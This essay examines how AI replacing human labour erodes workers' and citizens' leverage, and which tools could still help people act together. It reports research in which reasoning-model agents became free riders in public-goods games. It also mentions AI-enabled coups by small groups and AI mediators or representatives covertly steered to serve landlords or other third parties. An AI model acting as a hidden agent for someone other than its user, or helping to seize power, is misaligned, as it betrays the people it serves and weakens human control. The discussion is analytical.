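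## What a group can still withhold when AI can replace its members

Perfect coordination doesn't help a group much if the other side loses very little when the group refuses to cooperate. Suppose the tenants prove who they are, trust one another's answers and begin their rent strike with all 100 taking part. They can still lose if the landlord now earns most of his money by renting the basement to a data centre, because he can do without their rent for a year and has little reason to lower it.

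Workers have the most to fear from this, because AI may be able to do the very work they withhold.

### How replacement weakens a strike

Suppose a company would lose $100 million if all its workers went on strike and nobody else could do their jobs. Meeting their demands would cost it $30 million. Let *V* be the $100 million, *s* the share of workers who strike, and *a* the share of their work that AI can cover. The strike then costs the company

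(1 − *a*) × *s* × *V*,

and the company gives in once this reaches $30 million. The workers therefore need a turnout of at least 0.3/(1 − *a*).

| Share of the work AI can cover | Loss if everyone strikes | Turnout needed to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | 30% |
| 50% | $50 million | 60% |
| 60% | $40 million | 75% |
| 70% | $30 million | 100% |
| 80% | $20 million | No turnout is enough |

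Coordination also gets harder well before it becomes useless. Suppose each of 100 workers has an independent 65% chance of joining a strike. At least 30 will almost certainly join, and the chance that at least 60 join is nearly nine in ten, but the chance that at least 75 join is only about one in 50. If AI goes from covering none of the work to covering 60% of it, the turnout needed rises from 30 to 75, and the strike will almost certainly fail even though the workers are as angry as before. Workers who understand this will also be less willing to join.

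If the company could switch on the AI within a day of a walkout, the workers have less leverage even while they all still have their jobs. They can still win some demands. When AI covers 80% of the work, a full strike costs the company $20 million, so it should accept a demand that costs $15 million.

### Why rulers have needed people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, they think institutions look after people because they depend on them for money and for staying in power. A state funded by taxes on wages gains from good schools and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive. If AI does most of the work and the state taxes AI companies instead, it no longer gets that return.

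Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its money from natural resources has less need of a productive population. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If governments come to depend on AI companies as oil states depend on oil, they would take that as a sign that the curse has begun.

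But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-serving autocrats. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers build welfare states because they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis could still withhold their obedience, even though they didn't supply most of the state's money.

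Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a state with advanced AI. A ruler who gave in could return to repression once the danger passed. Better surveillance could also reveal nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

Even dictators have needed many people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that a government can't do too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Suppose a crackdown takes 1,000 soldiers and the ruler has 1,500. If 501 refuse, he can't go ahead. If drones can do the work of 800 soldiers, he needs only 200 willing ones, so 1,301 would have to refuse.

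Tom Davidson and others have studied AI-enabled coups, the most sudden form of this loss of leverage, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without the many helpers it would once have needed. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI will make coups easier overall. Fewer people would have to go along with one, but software could also enforce rules about who may give orders. Those rules might stop a rebellious general but would offer little protection against whoever controls the software.

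Military technology has shifted power between the few and the many before. Drago and Laine describe research by McInnes and colleagues on bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell. Such examples make the argument plausible, but they don't show how quickly a modern democracy would change if it no longer needed most people's work.

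### A representative with nothing to bargain with

Greenblatt hoped that personal AI would help people use the power they have now. In *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, a discussion of his plan, a critic asked what an AI representative could do for a manual worker whom robots had completely outclassed. She would have almost nothing to bargain with. The critic asked whether the AIs were supposed to organise people to march on and seize data centres.

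The objection is strong if the representative arrives after the worker has lost her job, her savings and any real say in politics. When AI can do all of the work (*a* is 100%), a strike costs the company nothing, so a good negotiator can win no more than a poor one. The objection is weaker if the representative arrives earlier, because advice about timing could then be very valuable. Suppose AI covers half of the work today and will probably cover 80% when the contract comes up for renewal. The workers can win $30 million now but at most $20 million later. A good representative might advise them to ask for company shares instead of a pay rise, because the company can cut wages once it no longer needs the workers but can't easily take back their shares.

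Drago and Laine expect AI to replace labour before it transforms coordination, though their argument for this is fairly brief. They would welcome tools that help people coordinate, but they don't want to bet humanity's future on those tools alone.

### What workers have won so far

Two large American strikes show what workers can achieve while machines still can't do most of their work. Film and television writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won limits on AI, including a rule that studios can't require a writer to use it. In October 2024, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days and won a raise of about 62% over six years. They reached a separate agreement on automation the following January.

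If the model is right, these strikes worked partly because employers could not quickly replace the strikers. Chatbots in 2023 could not reliably write a good television series, and a port can't install automated cranes during a strike. Both groups also had strong unions that could get a high turnout. But the model doesn't show how much of each result came from leverage rather than public sympathy or the employers' other worries. Neither case shows what would happen if AI could already do 70% of the work.

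The people who build AI have had unusual leverage because they are hard to replace. According to research cited in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025), they have bargaining power because their skills are scarce and in high demand, and they can act together because they share a culture. In 2018, Google employees pressured the company into withdrawing from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense AI project. Reis also cites evidence that large AI companies have since done more military work with less resistance from their staff.

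Scarcity may not protect these workers for long. Drago and Laine note that companies compete for a star researcher partly because they can't copy her. Anyone with enough computing power could run many copies of an equally good AI researcher.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon had more than 1,200 (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

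The letter made it easier for employees to see how many others shared their concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. But some people who signed the same text held very different views. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed anyway because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

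The signatories had leverage, but they asked for government action without threatening to stop work if they didn't get it. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so this wasn't a dispute between workers and bosses. As the letter mentions, competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, so a strike would probably have had to cover several companies to achieve much.

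*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly to the call, while Meta declined to comment. Politicians were harder to persuade. In September, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and executives called for a slowdown, President Trump dismissed the warnings of catastrophe as "a hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said industries could regulate themselves, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

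A voluntary agreement of 308 words followed. AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* describes it as asking AI companies to follow safety protocols and monitor their own progress. The agreement falls far short of international tools for controlling the pace of AI. The government had little to lose by ignoring the letter, since the signatories kept working. A threat to stop work might have got more attention, but finding 1,100 people willing to make it would have been much harder.

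Speaking out can be risky even without a strike. According to AP, three researchers said in October that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". If AI becomes able to do researchers' jobs, they will have less leverage to protect colleagues who speak out.

### What people could still withhold

People who lose leverage at work can still withhold their votes. AI can't replace voters as long as the law lets only people vote and elections decide who governs. Losing 100,000 votes hurts a politician equally whether those voters have jobs or not.

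Norway is an encouraging example. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. This suggests that citizens' existing institutions could matter more than their value as workers. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary, but they warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway and that freedom has been declining around the world.

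Legal rights and ownership also don't depend on having a job. An unemployed tenant can still take her landlord to court, and a shareholder still gets her dividends. Both need a state that enforces the rules, so these forms of leverage are safer if people also keep their votes. They are also unequal, since a worker who owns no shares has no capital to withhold.

Consumers can refuse to buy, but their leverage depends on how much they have to spend. If a million customers spend $100 million a year at a shop and their incomes fall by half, a complete boycott might cost the shop only $50 million a year. Drago and Laine argue that much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers, with companies selling energy, land and machines to each other and to the state. Until then, companies that sell to the public benefit when people have money, though each would prefer that someone else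 pay them.

Physical work may keep its value longer than office work, because robots lag behind software. Electricians could become more powerful if AI companies need them to build data centres and can't automate their work. But people who lose office jobs may train as electricians, which would make strikers easier to replace even if no robot can do the job.

### New bottlenecks

In the strike model, every worker's absence costs the company the same amount. In practice, production often depends on a few people. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's work, but its data centre shuts down unless 50 technicians maintain the cooling system. If all 50 walk out, the company could lose the whole $100 million. AI can therefore increase some workers' leverage while eliminating their colleagues'.

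A group of 50 technicians can also organise more easily than a workforce of thousands. But they may use their leverage to raise their own pay, and nothing obliges them to bargain for people who have already lost their jobs. The company also has a strong reason to automate the cooling system next.

Residents can hold up a data centre when the company needs land, electricity and permits from their town. Their leverage depends on where else the company can go. If it needs three sites and ten towns are suitable, eight towns have to refuse before it runs short. Each town may be tempted to accept for the tax revenue, especially if it expects another town to accept anyway. The company could divide the towns with separate offers, much as an employer can divide workers with personalised pay.

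Opposition to data centres has become a political force in the United States. The writer Jasmine Sun said in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that people were intensely worried and angry about data centres in mid-August 2026, and that this anger then combined with fears about AI safety. The resulting coalition included people on the left who had distrusted AI safety advocates because they saw them as part of Silicon Valley. Her account is an observer's impression, and it doesn't show that local opposition has forced AI companies to change their plans.

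### Would displaced workers act together?

If AI threatens lawyers, programmers and drivers at the same time, they may find they have more in common than they thought. Drago and Laine think large-scale redistribution is unlikely, but that it could happen if a new movement grows quickly, perhaps because people without jobs have more time for politics.

Workers could find it harder to unite if they lose their jobs gradually. Drago and Laine expect large companies to start by hiring fewer junior staff, then to replace people level by level. People a company never hired can't strike against it. If the company has five equally large levels of staff and replaces one at a time, most employees can at first tell themselves they are safe. Those who stay may benefit for a while, because AI makes them more productive.

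In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that people are losing their roles before they can form the shared identity that a union needs. He describes an experienced software engineer who no longer really writes code and seemed proud to call himself an "AI manager". Natali wants displaced workers to own part of the capital that replaced them. His article is an opinion piece, and one engineer's pride doesn't show how most workers feel.

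A shared cause would give people a reason to act together, but it wouldn't restore the value of their labour. If a million former office workers stopped looking for jobs in protest, employers who no longer wanted to hire them would lose nothing. Those workers' votes could still decide a close election, though.

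## Tools and institutions that could help people act together

People who still have votes, money or skills to withhold need a way to withhold them together. The tool or institution that would help depends on why their group is failing to act. For example, a pledge scheme can deal with free riding, but it doesn't help workers whose employer no longer needs their labour.

| Why the group fails | What could help |
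|---|---|
| Members leave the cost to others | Pledges that count only if others pledge too, compulsory dues, taxes |
| Members doubt that others will act | Secret signatures that come out together, binding promises |
| Only each member knows what the result is worth to her | Proof of losses, or a vote that binds everyone |
| The other side bargains better | A union, or tax-funded AI representatives |
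| The other side no longer needs the group | Votes, legal rights and shares that people secured earlier |

Companies and governments can use most of these tools too, and they sometimes have more to gain from them.

### Pledges with a refund bonus

In an assurance contract, people pledge money towards a shared aim, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a target. Crowdfunding websites such as Kickstarter work this way. *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), an essay by the economist Alex Tabarrok in Cato Unbound, argues that this solves the assurance problem, because nobody's money can be wasted, but doesn't fully solve free riding. Tabarrok would improve the contract by paying pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails.

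Suppose ten tenants want to bring a case against their landlord. The case costs $600 and is worth $100 to each of them. An organiser asks each tenant to pledge $60, and the case goes ahead only if all ten do. If anyone declines, those who pledged get their money back plus $5.

If the other nine all pledge, a tenant gains $40 by pledging and nothing by declining, because the case can't go ahead without her. If at least one neighbour declines, the case can't go ahead anyway, and she earns $5 by pledging. Pledging is therefore best whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Tabarrok (1998) named the scheme after this term in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. A loyal AI representative that advised a tenant not to contribute to the legal fund would advise her to sign this contract.

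The bonus matters even though the organiser never has to pay it if every tenant sees that pledging is her best choice. Without it, a tenant who expects two neighbours to decline gets nothing whether she pledges or not, so she has no reason to pledge. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of pledging and declining, 1,014 would then be stable, meaning that no tenant could do better by changing only her own choice. Only one of those, in which everyone pledges, would pay for the case. With the bonus, anyone who declines could do better by pledging, so the only stable combination is the one in which everyone pledges.

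However, the organiser may keep most of the gain. Tabarrok assumes a profit-seeking organiser who asks for slightly less than the case is worth. At $99 each, the organiser would make $390 and each tenant would gain $1. Competition between organisers should push the price down towards $60, but Tabarrok notes that people need some coordination to choose the best offer. AI representatives could help them coordinate.

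The landlord can also defeat the contract by paying one tenant to refuse. A tenant who refuses gives up only $40, so a payment of $41 could stop a case worth $1,000 to the group. Keeping the pledges confidential until all ten tenants have made them would give the landlord less time to do this.

### Why free riding returns

To protect the case against a single refusal, the organiser could ask for eight pledges of $75 instead of ten of $60. A tenant's choice then looks like this:

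| Other tenants who pledge | Her result if she pledges | Her result if she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | $5 | $0 |
| 7 | $25 | $0 |
| 8 or 9 | $25 | $100 |

If eight others pledge, she is better off declining, because the case goes ahead without her money. In Tabarrok's model, exactly as many people pledge as the contract requires and the rest benefit without paying, so here eight would pay and two would not.

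The case is still funded in that outcome, but every tenant would like to be one of the two. If they can't agree beforehand on who those two will be, and each pledges with the same probability, that probability is about 65%, and the contract succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Their AI representatives could draw lots, but Dixit and Olson's work suggests that a tenant who ignores the draw can do better than one who takes part.

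Requiring everyone to sign isn't practical in a large group. If each person has a 1% chance of missing the message, ten people all sign about 90% of the time, 100 people about 37% of the time, and 1,000 people almost never. In the group of 1,000, about 990 people would typically sign, and the organiser would owe each of them $5.

Free riding doesn't return if the organiser can exclude people who didn't pledge. Tabarrok shows that each person then does best by pledging, whatever others do and however many pledges the contract requires. An organiser could exclude people from a legal advice line that only members can call, but not from the benefits of a ruling that lowers everyone's rent.

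### When people value the result differently

An organiser also has to guess what the result is worth to people. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, and only that person knows it. Ignoring the project's cost, the organiser does best by requiring pledges from about half of the group, and the contract succeeds about half of the time.

Tabarrok wrote that the organiser's expected profit would then grow in proportion to the group's size. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is a mathematical error and that profit grows only with the square root of the group's size. Tabarrok's formula supports the post, because profit in it depends on the chance that exactly the required number of people sign, which makes every signer pivotal, and that chance shrinks as the group grows.

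By this formula, an organiser can expect to raise about $400 from 100 people who together value the project at $10,000, and about $4,000 from 10,000 people who together value it at $1 million. This fits Mailath and Postlewaite's finding that voluntary agreements fail in large groups when people have private information. One commenter on the post concluded that organisers of large campaigns would still need a benefactor.

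The problem disappears if the organiser knows that everyone values the project at some minimum amount and asks each person for slightly less. The post suggests that very advanced AI could predict how much people value the project well enough to help. But an organiser who can predict what the project is worth to each person can also charge each person nearly that much, and large companies have the most data for such predictions.

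Refund bonuses also do fairly well in the laboratory. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten students two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each of them. Students could give any amount and see what others gave.

| Bonus if the project failed | Projects that got their money |
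|---|---|
| None | 43.5% |
| 20% of any pledge | 60.5% |
| 20% of pledges from the first minute only | 67.0% |

The difference between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost less, and students kept giving after it expired. Without a bonus, groups that started slowly rarely recovered.

A bonus may also show that the organiser is confident in the project. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it. If a law firm promises the tenants a bonus, the tenants can take that as some evidence that the firm believes in the case.

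### Keeping names secret until enough people sign

An organiser can refund a pledge, but a whistleblower whose name is public can't become anonymous again, as *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) points out. Opponents can also concentrate their retaliation on the first people to speak.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses a contract in which people privately sign a statement and an administrator publishes all the names together once enough people have signed. For instance, a letter from university staff might become public only with 200 signatures, and otherwise the administrator would destroy it. Unlike a survey, which could show how many people agree, the contract could produce a group willing to stand behind the statement in public.

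The tenants could use such a contract for their rent strike, which needs 60 people. A willing tenant would no longer have to be 71% sure of her neighbours before signing, because a failed attempt wouldn't expose her. Once the 60 names were revealed, each signer would want to strike as long as the others did, so the promise would need little enforcement. The tenants would still need some extra signatures in case people dropped out. If each signer has a 5% chance of dropping out, the chance that at least 60 tenants would strike is less than 5% with 60 signatures and about 95% with 66.

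In Cashman's model, the contract needs a core of people who will sign whatever happens and a target that the group can reach. Its advantage over open signing can also be modest. In one numerical example, where a higher number means better conditions for speaking out, people join at 0.618 or above under the contract and at 0.643 or above when everyone signs openly.

American unions already use something similar. Workers sign cards without their employer seeing the names, and once 30% have signed, the union can ask a government agency to hold an election.

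A landlord could set up a false contract to collect the names of tenants he considers troublemakers. He could also get allies to sign and then publicly withdraw, and proof of personhood wouldn't stop them if they were real tenants. Cashman therefore recommends using either an independent administrator or a cryptographic system that doesn't require trust in any single party, and setting the target high enough to allow for withdrawals. Companies could also misuse the tool to form illegal cartels. Five property companies could secretly agree to raise rents only if all five signed, and a failed attempt would leave less evidence.

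### Commitments that other people's AI can check

AI representatives need a way to show that they will keep their promises. The simplest way is to put money aside. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can hold pledges and release them when the total reaches a funding target, so people don't have to trust a crowdfunding company.

Agents could also read one another's code. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how programs that do this can cooperate even if they meet only once. Each of the 100 tenants could let a program handle her legal-fund payment, with the program paying only if all the others are running the same program. If one tenant switched to a program that never pays, the others' programs wouldn't pay either, and she would lose the $200 she gains when everyone pays.

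This works for the same reason as the contract that needs every signature, and it has the same weakness. If the programs would go ahead with only 80 tenants, the other 20 could free-ride.

People also can't easily predict what a language model will do by reading its code. A small program that controls only the payment is much easier to check. Secure hardware can prove which program is running, but people then have to trust the hardware's maker. A tenant could also run a second agent with different instructions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) points out that people can copy, replace or reconfigure agents, which makes penalties and reputations less effective. It proposes holding identifiable people or organisations responsible for their agents and keeping records of what the agents do.

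Companies may benefit more from verifiable commitments than individuals, because they have more money to put at risk. Such commitments also make threats believable. If a landlord could commit his software to seeking the eviction of everyone who joins a rent strike, even if he later preferred to settle, fewer tenants would dare to join.

### AI agents in public-goods games

Several experiments have tested whether AI agents contribute to a common cause. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in. Agents could join a group that allowed members to punish each other. The paper reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem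 before answering, became free riders.

*CoopEval* (2026), by Tewolde and colleagues, tested models from six families in four games, including a public-goods game. Its main result, as summarised in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), was that every model failed to cooperate without a mechanism to support cooperation. Contracts and mediation helped most, ahead of repeating the game or letting agents build reputations.

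The way a choice is presented also affects how much agents contribute. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents gave about 60% of their $20 when contributions were visible and 35% when they were not. In experiments with people, visibility raised contributions by only 6%. The agents also gave more when the game was called "Teamwork" than when it was called "Taxation", as people do. Whoever writes the instructions for a million personal agents could therefore influence how much those agents give.

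*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested problems that depend more on confidence in others. In one game, 15 agents with money in a bank decided each round whether to withdraw it. The bank could survive if most kept their money in, but had to sell assets at a loss if too many withdrew. In another game, 15 investors could each pledge one unit to a project that needed 14 units.

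Without a way to make commitments, the bank failed in 77% of the runs and the project in 23%. When depositors could form a coalition whose members' money stayed in the bank until they gave notice, the bank failed in only 26%. Coalitions also worked best for the project. In a third game, about lending to a company, unpaid agreements proposed by the borrower did better. Paying people to commit was not the best method overall. Groups that succeeded usually committed early, like the students who received the early bonus.

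This is encouraging for groups that want to organise themselves, but each run used copies of a single model, and the simulation enforced every commitment. Agents that serve real people might trust each other less, and their owners might tell them to leave the coalition.

Other researchers have studied what happens when people hand their decisions to software. They often use a collective-risk game, in which a group has to contribute enough over several rounds to reach a target or risk losing the money its members kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that cooperation and success rose when people delegated, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, suggests that delegation works as a commitment, because people can't change course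 mid-game when others annoy them.

VUB's *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially* describes a study by Ines Terrucha and colleagues in which people programmed their own delegates. Those who delegated gave more but weren't more successful. Some groups narrowly missed the target because their programs were imprecise and nobody could correct them during play. Researcher Tom Lenaerts concluded that such agents are "not a magical solution".

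These delegates mostly did what their users had decided beforehand, so the results don't show what a representative would do if its user told it only to look after her money. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes a larger programme, designed for 3,200 participants, in which Terrucha and Nils Köbis are comparing simple rule-based delegates with language models.

### Reaching agreement and acting on it

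AI can also help people decide what they want to do together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups in the United Kingdom gave the system their written opinions on political questions, and it drafted statements that it predicted the group would support. Participants ranked and criticised these drafts, and the system then produced a revised statement.

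The study involved more than 5,000 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members were closer to agreement afterwards. A separate test with a demographically representative citizens' assembly gave similar results.

But people give up very little by endorsing a statement. All ten tenants could agree that somebody should sue the landlord and still each wait for someone else to pay the $600. The Habermas Machine could be more useful when people want to act but have different demands, as when boycotters need to agree on what price to demand. If everyone could see that the others endorsed the same demand, that would also help create common knowledge.

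A company could use such a system to settle a dispute between departments and then order them to carry out the agreement, but the tenants can't order one another to carry out theirs. Whoever runs the system also influences the result. A landlord who offered his tenants an AI mediator could instruct it to favour mild statements, and they might not notice.

### Coordinating data

People can sometimes change how an algorithm treats them by changing the data they give it. Moritz Hardt and colleagues studied this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). For example, freelancers might all add the same unusual phrase to their CVs, so that a website's software learns to associate the phrase with a particular skill.

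The group can be small if the phrase is rare. Suppose a website trains its software on 100,000 CVs, and 40 people outside the group use the phrase. In the simplest version of the model, the software follows the majority of CVs containing the phrase, so slightly more than 40 freelancers could determine how it responds to the phrase. In tests on tens of thousands of real CVs, Hardt and colleagues found that groups supplying a very small share of the data could strongly influence the software.

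Pooling pay data could help drivers see what a company is doing, but the company would keep what it has already learned about them. It could also keep learning. If half of its drivers stop accepting low offers and the other half continue, the company can still see how little some drivers will work for.

Free riding is less of a problem when only people who use the phrase benefit. But the phrase stops working if the company notices and ignores it. A company that can create 1,000 fake accounts can also act as a group without persuading anyone.

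### Unions

A union can address several obstacles to collective action at once. Dues pay for its work, a strike ballot shows how many members are willing to act, and a single contract makes it harder for the employer to divide workers with separate offers. AI could make a union cheaper to run by checking contracts, answering members' questions and finding grievances they share.

Employers can use the same software, and they can form associations to bargain together. Members control a union through elections, but each member may rely on others to check on its leaders. Personal AI could summarise the union's accounts and votes for each member. But if the union supplied that AI, its leaders could influence what members heard about them.

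### Public AI representatives

Governments could pay for AI representatives out of taxes. At $10 a month per person, a service for ten million people would cost $1.2 billion a year. The government would collect the money from everyone, so nobody could leave the cost to others. This could reduce the gap between tenants and landlords, though a rich company could still buy more computing power. Public funding wouldn't by itself end other kinds of free riding.

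Government control of the service is a serious problem, because a tenant whose landlord is the city council shouldn't have to rely on an AI that the council can reprogram. Governments already pay lawyers who argue against them in court. This works when professional rules and independent judges protect the lawyer's duty to the client. AI representatives would need similar protection, such as independent inspections and a right to sue if the service secretly works for someone else.

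Another option is to give people vouchers and let them choose between private providers. That would make it harder for a government to control every representative at once, but it would give more power to AI companies. Citizens would also need to be able to switch providers without losing everything their representative had learned about them.

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, addresses part of the problem through its Scaling Trust programme. In the programme thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents that act as people's "faithful representatives" and can mobilise, negotiate and verify on their behalf with little effort. Each agent would hold its user's private information and pursue its own objectives.

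Such research could reduce transaction costs and help strangers trust each other's agents. If the resulting tools are open to everyone, landlords and lobbyists will benefit too, and perhaps sooner. Public funding could still help ordinary people if it pays for tools that companies have little reason to build, such as software that keeps a union's signatures secret.

### A state that answers to its citizens

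Kulveit's remedy is a state committed to empowering its citizens. Such a state could protect unions, ban offers that divide workers, and tax people to pay for public goods. Before people lose their leverage at work, it could also give them a share in the wealth that AI produces. Voluntary pledges can't do most of this on a national scale.

Compulsion has drawbacks too. Tabarrok writes in Cato Unbound that the state avoids free riders by creating "forced riders", who have to pay more for something than it is worth to them. And a state that no longer depends on its citizens might not use its powers to benefit them.

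Voting gives citizens some control, but between elections somebody has to check whether the government is keeping its promises. An independent auditor could do some of this, if the government can't dismiss the auditor for finding broken promises.
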